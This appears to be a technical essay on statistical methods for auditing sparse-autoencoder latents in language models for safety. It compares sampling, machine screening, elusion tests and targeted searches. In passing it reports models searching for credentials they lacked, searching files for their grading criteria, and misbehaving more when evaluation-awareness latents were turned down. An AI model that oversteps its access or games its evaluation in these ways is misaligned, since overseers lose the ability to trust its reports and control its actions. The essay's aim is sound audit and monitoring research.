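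The total in the effect-weighted share is a sum of effects measured in separate experiments, which can be larger or smaller than the combined effect of all the latents. A bound of 0.1 percent on this share therefore doesn't mean that unsafe latents cause at most 0.1 percent of the model's behaviour. Later parts of a network can also compensate for a missing component, which makes the component look less important than it was in the intact network.

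Backups are a particular problem for a safety audit because the auditor would never draw either of the two latents in the first case, even though either might fail the effect test when turned up. Weights based on forced activation would probably give both a reasonable chance of being drawn, because these weights measure what a latent adds, whether or not the model can work without it.

Removing many latents together can expose some backups. Kramár and colleagues use random groups to check for important components that the gradient estimates missed. They set aside the components with the largest gradient estimates, change random groups of the rest, and compare the average result for groups that contain a given component with the average for groups that don't. This gives an upper bound on the largest missed effect. But the calculation assumes the effects within a group roughly add up, so it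 is least reliable when components interact strongly.

### How concentrated the effect is

Repeated draws of the same latent save the inspectors work, as they do with firing weights. If 1,000 latents shared half the total effect equally, 3,000 draws would yield at most about 2,280 different latents, which would take about 190 hours to judge instead of 250.

On narrow tasks, the effect seems to be concentrated in a few latents. Marks and colleagues studied how two small language models choose between singular and plural verbs. They ranked latents by estimated effect, kept the highest, and set the rest to their average values. About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma 2 2B accounted for most of the models' performance. With neurons, it took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B to account for half of the performance.

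The comparison makes the dictionaries look better than they are, because some of the nodes were reconstruction errors, each of which can contain many features. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the models. Marks and colleagues also excluded the first third of each circuit from the test, because early latents often respond to specific words, which differed between the training and test examples. A few hundred latents may be enough for verb agreement, but ordinary conversation may use many thousands.

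In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence on single latents. They tested latents that respond to one word and its variants, because it is clear which output such a latent should affect. They removed each latent wherever it fired in about 500,000 tokens of web text and measured the change in the word's logit, the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. For comparison, they removed random latents of similar strength from the same dictionary and measured the same logit at the same positions.

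They did this in all 208 available layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of them, removing the single-word latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the comparison latents, after correction for the number of tests. So these latents usually do affect the output, though often by very little. With Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the median removal lowered the logit by only 0.0024, while the average in the last quarter of the layers was 0.26. A minority of latents, mostly late in the model, must therefore have had most of the effect.

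The comparison latents had almost no effect, but Cho and colleagues measured that effect on a word the latents had no particular connection with, so the result doesn't show that most latents are unimportant. Single-word latents also made up at most about 1 percent of each dictionary, and nobody knows whether latents for deception or blackmail behave the same way.

A latent's weight also depends on the depth of its layer. In the same Gemma dictionaries, removing a latent in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit about 13 times as much, on average, as removing one in the first quarter. Early removals did more to disrupt the layers that followed. If an auditor pooled all the layers and weighted latents by their effect on the final output, late layers would probably get most of the draws. Drawing a separate effect-weighted sample from each layer would avoid this but would require more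 inspection.

### Effects measured through a dictionary

Two dictionaries for the same model can also give the same concept very different weights. Cho and colleagues compared latents for the word fragment "al", as in "et al.", at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Removing one dictionary's latent lowered the logit by 0.38, and removing another's lowered it by 2.72. The second latent would be about seven times as likely to enter an effect-weighted sample.

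Cho and colleagues found a similar contrast in how removing a latent affected a word's rank among the model's likely outputs, read from the same layer. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98 percent of latents in a family of dictionaries called LlamaScope, but only 62 to 71 percent in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2. They take this to mean that other latents can replace the missing one under LlamaScope. But the two families also cover different models, so this comparison alone can't show that the dictionaries are responsible. The measures also don't fully agree, since removing LlamaScope latents from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the logit by a median of 0.37, far more than in the Gemma models.

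A harder problem arises when the dictionary replaces part of the network's computation. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point. A transcoder instead predicts a layer's output from its input, which makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. But a transcoder can predict the right output without computing it the way the network does. Researchers use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how well the transcoder's method matches the network's.

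*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. A transcoder trained on random lists learned this calculation almost exactly. Olah then made one particular list 5 percent of the training data. The new transcoder learned a latent that detected that list and output a memorised answer, because using one latent in place of three made its activity sparser. The original layer contains no such mechanism.

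An auditor who measured effects inside the second transcoder would give weight to a mechanism that doesn't exist in the network. The error might appear only on unusual inputs, such as a backdoor trigger, because both methods give the same answer on ordinary text. Olah tried to fix this by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the original layer does. This removed the memorised latent but left some others slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

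The problem is less serious for the ablations in the invented audit, because they subtract one direction from the real network's activations and so measure a real effect of that edit. But the direction comes from the dictionary, and the network may not use it as a separate unit. Auditors should therefore calculate the weights by editing the original model, and treat the effect-weighted share, like prevalence, as a property of one particular dictionary.

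### Splitting the draws between equal chance and effect

An equal-chance sample can miss a few latents that have most of the effect, and an effect-weighted sample can miss millions that have almost none. An auditor can cover both by tossing a coin before each draw. On heads, the computer picks a latent with equal chance, and on tails it picks one by weight. If the list has $N$ latents and $w_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total weight, the chance of picking latent $i$ on any one draw is

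$$q_i = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{2}\,w_i$$

Adding this up over all the unsafe latents gives the chance that a draw picks an unsafe one. The first terms add up to half the prevalence, $p$, and the second terms to half the weighted share, $V$:

$$Q = \frac{p+V}{2}$$

If 3,000 draws include no unsafe latent, $Q$ is at most 0.1 percent by the rule of three, so $p+V$ is at most 0.2 percent. Neither share can be negative, so each is at most 0.2 percent. Both bounds follow from the bound on $Q$, so the chance that at least one of them is too low is at most 5 percent. In the invented audit, unsafe latents could number up to 24,000 or account for up to 0.2 percent of the total effect, but not both at once.

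The auditor could instead draw two separate samples of 1,500 latents, one with equal chance and one by weight. Allowing each bound a 2.5 percent chance of error keeps the total at 5 percent. If neither sample contains an unsafe latent, each bound is about $3.7/1{,}500$, or 0.25 percent. For the equal-chance sample, this means at most about 29,500 unsafe latents in the dictionary.

The mixed design gives tighter bounds here only because it doesn't split the 5 percent error allowance in two. An auditor who planned to treat the two separate samples as a single test could also reach 0.2 percent, because the chance that both are clean is about $e^{-1{,}500(p+V)}$, which falls to 5 percent when $p+V$ is 0.2 percent. Separate samples are easier to explain, and each supports its own estimate if the inspectors find an unsafe feature, but the mixed design needs only one list of draws and one calculation.

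The equal-chance half also gives every latent on the list some chance of selection. The IRS, the American tax authority, requires taxpayers who base an estimate on a sample to give each unit a known chance of selection above zero. In the mixed design, even a latent with no measured effect has about a one in 8,000 chance of entering the sample. If it is sampled and turns out to be unsafe, it counts as about 8,000 latents in an estimate of the total, compared with as many as 33 million under firing weights.

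The auditor can split the draws unevenly. If three-quarters of them give every latent an equal chance, the bound on prevalence falls to 0.13 percent, but the bound on the weighted share rises to 0.4 percent. Getting both down to 0.1 percent takes 6,000 draws, or up to 500 hours. The auditor has to choose the split and the weight before drawing the sample. If the main worry is a hidden trigger, weighting by the effect of forced activation is better than weighting by average effect, because a latent that rarely fires on the reference text can still get a large weight.

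## Screening every feature by machine and sampling the rest

Weighting changes which latents inspectors read, but they still read only 3,000 of the 12 million. In a two-stage audit, a language model labels every latent and people inspect the ones it flags. People also inspect a random sample of the unflagged latents to check what the model missed.

Lawyers use the same design to find relevant documents among millions. Software picks out the documents most likely to be relevant, and people read them. The lawyers then check a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. They call this an elusion test because it looks for relevant documents that eluded the search. According to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, a guide for specialists in electronic evidence, elusion tests are replacing older checks partly because relevant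 documents can be too rare for ordinary random samples to work well. Rarity is also a problem for elusion tests, at least when the aim is an upper bound.

### What a clean elusion test allows

Suppose the language model flags 1 percent of the invented audit's list, or 120,000 latents. Inspectors read all of those, then draw 3,000 from the other 11.88 million and find none unsafe. By the rule of three, at most 0.1 percent of the unflagged latents are unsafe, or about 11,900 latents. That is barely below the bound of 12,000 that the same sample result gave without screening, because the screen removed only 1 percent of the list.

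Screening is much better than random sampling for finding unsafe latents. Suppose the list contains 1,000 unsafe latents and the machine flags 900 of them. Inspectors find one about every 11 hours by reading flagged latents, compared with about every 1,000 hours by reading at random. But reading all 120,000 flagged latents takes 10,000 hours, 40 times as long as the original audit, so the auditor may need a stricter screen.

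### Inferring the number missed from the screen's sensitivity

If the auditor knows the screen's sensitivity, $s$, the number of unsafe latents found gives an estimate of the number missed:

$$\text{missed} = \text{found}\times\frac{1-s}{s}$$

| Sensitivity of the screen | Estimated number missed if inspectors find 900 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 100 |
| 75% | 300 |
| 50% | 900 |
| 10% | 8,100 |
| 7% | 12,000 |

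The clean elusion test rules out only sensitivities below about 7 percent. The auditor has to rely almost entirely on the 90 percent sensitivity figure to get from 11,900 down to 100.

That sensitivity figure has to hold for the unsafe latents in this dictionary, including kinds nobody has thought of. If the machine flagged 90 of 100 known unsafe latents in the auditor's test, the lower bound on its sensitivity is about 84 percent, which allows about 180 missed latents. The true number missed could be far higher if the known latents were unusually easy to recognise. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors judged every flagged latent correctly.

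An auditor who finds no unsafe latents among the flagged ones could make a much stronger claim if every unsafe latent had the same independent chance of being flagged. If that chance were 90 percent, two unsafe latents would both be missed only 1 percent of the time, so the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that there is at most one in total. Even a 10 percent chance would limit the total to 28. However, an average sensitivity of 10 percent could mean that the machine always flags latents for insecure code, which make up a tenth of the unsafe ones, and never flags the rest, in which case finding nothing would rule out only latents for insecure code.

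This is a realistic worry for a machine that reads text examples, because text is a poor guide to what a latent does. *SAFER* describes such a screen, which selects the latents whose activity differs most between the preferred and rejected replies in a safety dataset, then keeps those that GPT-4o gives the top rating for relevance to safety. An elusion test of that screen would have to sample the latents dropped at both steps. Machine-written descriptions can also be too broad. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* describes them as having high recall but poor precision, so inspectors should expect false alarms.

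The auditor could have the machine apply the invented audit's effect test, but that takes 240 million runs, and testing each latent at one strength may not be enough. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model), Anthropic reports that it amplified a latent for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching for credentials it lacked, and the model stopped and refused. In some other settings, amplifying such latents moderately made misconduct more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. A screen that tested each latent only at its highest observed value could therefore pass one that does harm at half that value.

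### Errors among the latents people have already read

An elusion test can't detect an unsafe latent that the machine flagged and an inspector then passed. Lawyers have the same problem, and ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows its possible size with an invented collection of five million documents:

| | Judged relevant | Judged irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
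| Rechecked at random | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Found relevant on rechecking | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who samples only the unread documents estimates that the review found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant ones, or 76 percent. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 225,000 of 605,000, or 37 percent.

The gap can be large in practice too. An ACEDS article cites a 2026 test by the law firm Redgrave in which the elusion sample implied that a review had found every relevant document. When an expert read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier verdicts, the estimated share found was 64 percent. Courts in the lawsuits over insulin prices and sexual assaults by Uber drivers have rejected plans to use an elusion sample alone. The article's author has advised plaintiffs in both cases, so he has an interest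 in stricter checks, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

In the invented audit, the inspectors find 900 unsafe latents among the 120,000 flagged and pass the other 119,100. Suppose the auditor retests 500 of the passed latents more carefully and finds that five are unsafe. The estimate for all the passed latents is then about 1,200 unsafe, which is more than the inspectors found and 12 times the number that a machine with 90 percent sensitivity would have missed.

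### Stratified sampling

The lawyers' three-group check is an example of stratified sampling. The auditor divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Unsafe latents are likelier in some groups than others, so those groups can get more draws than their size alone would justify. To estimate the total, the auditor multiplies each group's size, $N_h$, by the unsafe share of its sample, $k_h/n_h$, and adds up the results:

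$$\hat K = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Suppose again that 900 of the 120,000 flagged latents are unsafe, along with 100 of the unflagged ones, but the auditor has time to read only 3,000 latents. An equal-chance sample would include about 30 flagged latents. In survey theory, the most precise estimate comes from making the number of draws from each group proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $N_h$ is the group's size and $p_h$ is its unsafe share. That gives about 700 flagged latents and 2,300 unflagged ones, and it reduces the standard error of the estimated unsafe total from about 2,000 latents to about 820. In practice the auditor has to guess the unsafe shares beforehand, and a bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

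A typical result would be five unsafe latents among the 700 flagged latents sampled and none among the 2,300 unflagged ones, for an estimate of about 860 in total. With a 2.5 percent chance of error allowed for each group, the upper bounds would be 2,000 unsafe latents in the flagged group and 19,000 in the unflagged group, or 21,000 together. In this example, an equal-chance sample of 3,000 would contain no unsafe latents 78 percent of the time, and would then give an upper bound of 12,000. Moving draws to the flagged latents improves the estimate but loosens the bound, because the bound depends mostly on how many unflagged latents the inspectors read.

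### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine labels with a few trusted human ones. In an audit, let $g_i$ be the machine's label for latent $i$, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and let $y_j$ be the inspector's verdict on latent $j$ in an equal-chance sample of $n$. The estimate of prevalence is

$$\hat p = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\lambda g_j\right)$$

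The original version, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator, sets $\lambda$ to 1. The first term is then the share of the list that the machine flags. The second term corrects that share by the average difference between the inspectors' verdicts and the machine's.

If the machine raises many false alarms, this estimate can be worse than one that ignores the machine. Suppose the machine flags 1 percent of the list and 27 of the 3,000 sampled latents, and the inspectors find only one unsafe latent, which is among the 27. The estimate is 1 percent minus the sample's false-alarm rate of 26/3,000, or 0.13 percent, which is 16,000 latents. If the sample had happened to contain 33 flagged latents instead of 27, the estimate would have been −8,000. The estimate from the inspectors' verdicts alone is 4,000 in both cases.

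A smaller $\lambda$ gives the machine's labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even when the machine's labels are biased. *PPI++* (2023) gives a way to choose $\lambda$ automatically. If only 900 of 120,000 flags are correct, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.0075, and the machine's labels reduce the variance by less than 1 percent. If the machine flagged only 1,000 latents and 900 of them were unsafe, the best $\lambda$ would be about 0.9, and the standard error would fall from 2,000 latents to about 870.

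Even with a machine that good, the usual confidence interval can be badly misleading. With $\lambda$ at 1, it is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{g-y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_g}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{g-y}$ is the variance of the differences between the machine and the inspectors, and $\hat\sigma^2_g$ is the variance of the machine's labels. If the machine is wrong about only 200 of the 12 million latents, most samples of 3,000 will contain no disagreements at all. The first variance is then zero, and the interval runs from about 940 to 1,060 unsafe latents. Yet by the rule of three, the machine and the inspectors could still disagree about as many as 12,000 latents, all of which might be unsafe ones that the machine passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that don't rely on the normal approximation, and an audit for rare latents would need one of those. Their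 method also requires labels that don't depend on the human verdicts in the sample, so a developer can't use the 3,000 verdicts to improve the screening prompt and then reuse them in the estimate.

Prediction-powered inference is more useful for common properties. If 5 percent of latents concerned crime and the machine mislabelled 1 percent of all latents, 3,000 human labels would estimate that share about as precisely as 14,000 would without the machine.

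### Safe-SAIL

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) is the most detailed published account of machine screening for safety-related latents. The team, from Alibaba and several universities, screened dictionaries for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The screening covered pornography, politics, violence and terror.

The team first chose which dictionary to study. They trained six on layer 17, each with 20,480 latents, and varied how many latents could be active per token. Five used the output of the layer's MLP (the part that contains its neurons) and one used the residual stream. Explaining every latent in all six would have cost too much, so they used a cheaper test. They took queries about a safety concept and had a language model rewrite each one without the concept, keeping the wording as close as possible, which gave 10,000 pairs. They then counted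 the latents that fired on the original but not on the rewrite in more than a quarter of the pairs.

| Maximum active latents per token | Location | Reconstruction error | Latents passing the cheap test | Safety-related latents after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MLP | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | MLP | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 200 | Residual stream | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 |
| 500 | MLP | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
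| 1,000 | MLP | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | MLP | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The simpler test ranked the dictionaries in the same order as the full explanations, except for one swapped pair. The dictionary with the smallest reconstruction error had no safety-related latents, so an auditor who chose by reconstruction error would have picked the worst one for this purpose.

Weng and colleagues selected latents for explanation using a benchmark with more than 70 risk categories. They kept a latent if more than 75 percent of the queries that activated it contained the concept, and if it fired on more than 20 percent of the queries containing the concept. A latent for one rare trigger would fail the second condition even if it fired only on that trigger.

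In the chosen dictionary, the 1,160 safety-related latents make up 5.7 percent of the list. The team released explanations for 1,758 latents from dictionaries at five layers, or about 1.7 percent of the total if all five dictionaries were the same size. Neither figure measures how common unsafe latents are, because the team selected latents by topic. The team also trained the dictionaries on queries and replies about these same four subjects, which probably produced many more latents for them than general text would.

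A language model wrote each explanation. Like Bricken and colleagues, the team scored an explanation by how well a second model could use it to predict the latent's firings. With DeepSeek-R1 as the writer, 80 percent of explanations scored above 0.2, compared with 72 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43 percent for QwQ-32B. When the second model judged only whether the latent fired in each of eight segments, instead of predicting a strength for every token, it generated about 55 percent fewer tokens, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.8. The paper does not give a total cost in money.

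Contractors labelled the firings of 200 randomly selected latents token by token, and the team compared the automated scores with scores based on those labels. This tests the scoring method, but estimating how many safety-related latents the filter discarded would have required an elusion test on the other 19,320. Inspecting a random 300 of those at five minutes each would take 25 hours, and finding no safety-related latents among them would limit the number missed to about 190.

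The team may have missed some latents. In one of its experiments, three latents tracked the model's recognition of pornographic websites but barely fired for OnlyFans, even though the model confidently classified it as an adult site. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on latents they had not observed, or may associate OnlyFans only weakly with explicit content.

They also ran steering tests on a few latents. Turning up one for pornography raised the share of unsafe replies from 22 to 74 percent, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 50 to 28 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. At the same steering strength, a latent for profanity raised the share of unsafe replies to abusive English queries from zero to 84 percent with a smaller loss on MMLU, which fell to 44 percent. At least some latents selected by topic would therefore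 count as unsafe by effect, though the team has not tested the other 1,700 or so.

### Targeted search in system cards

Developers usually look for particular latents instead of screening all of them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a search for latents related to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. The team chose four latents because their activity on tests of misconduct had increased during training. It found six more by ad hoc methods, such as checking which latents were active when the model said it was in a test. The latents' labels included "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream".

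The team turned down these latents, along with four directions derived from contrasting prompts, on 100 prompts that tempted the model to misbehave. The model normally never misbehaved on these prompts, but it did on up to 8 or 9 percent of them when the team turned down some of the directions. A reader of the label "Fake or suspicious content" would not expect harm from turning that latent down, and the invented audit could easily pass it as safe because it only turns latents up.

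As a control, Anthropic turned down ten random latents and saw no misconduct. If every latent had an equal chance of being chosen, this result would put an upper bound of 26 percent on the share of latents that cause misconduct when turned down in this way, or about 3.1 million on a list of 12 million. The control was meant to show that not just any disturbance makes the model misbehave. Ten latents were enough for that, but far too few for a useful bound.

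For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (gaming the measure used to score a task). An automated pipeline built contrasting examples of each concept and picked out the matching latents. The team then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a latent's peak activity reached the top 1 percent of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. An elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, would be useful here too.

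A targeted search can find latents that random sampling would almost certainly miss. If the auditor guesses the right concept, a single prompt can make even a very rare latent fire, and the auditor then has to look through about 100 active latents instead of 12 million. But the chance of finding a latent the auditor didn't think to look for is unknown, so a search that finds nothing doesn't bound the number of unsafe latents that remain.

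The auditor should use both methods and keep their counts separate. If a search finds five unsafe latents and a uniform random sample of 3,000 finds none, the list contains at least five unsafe latents and, at 95 percent confidence, at most about 12,000. Counting the five as if they came from the random sample would wrongly raise the upper bound to about 42,000. Adding 27,000 latents that a search had cleared to the random sample would wrongly lower the bound from about 12,000 to 1,200.
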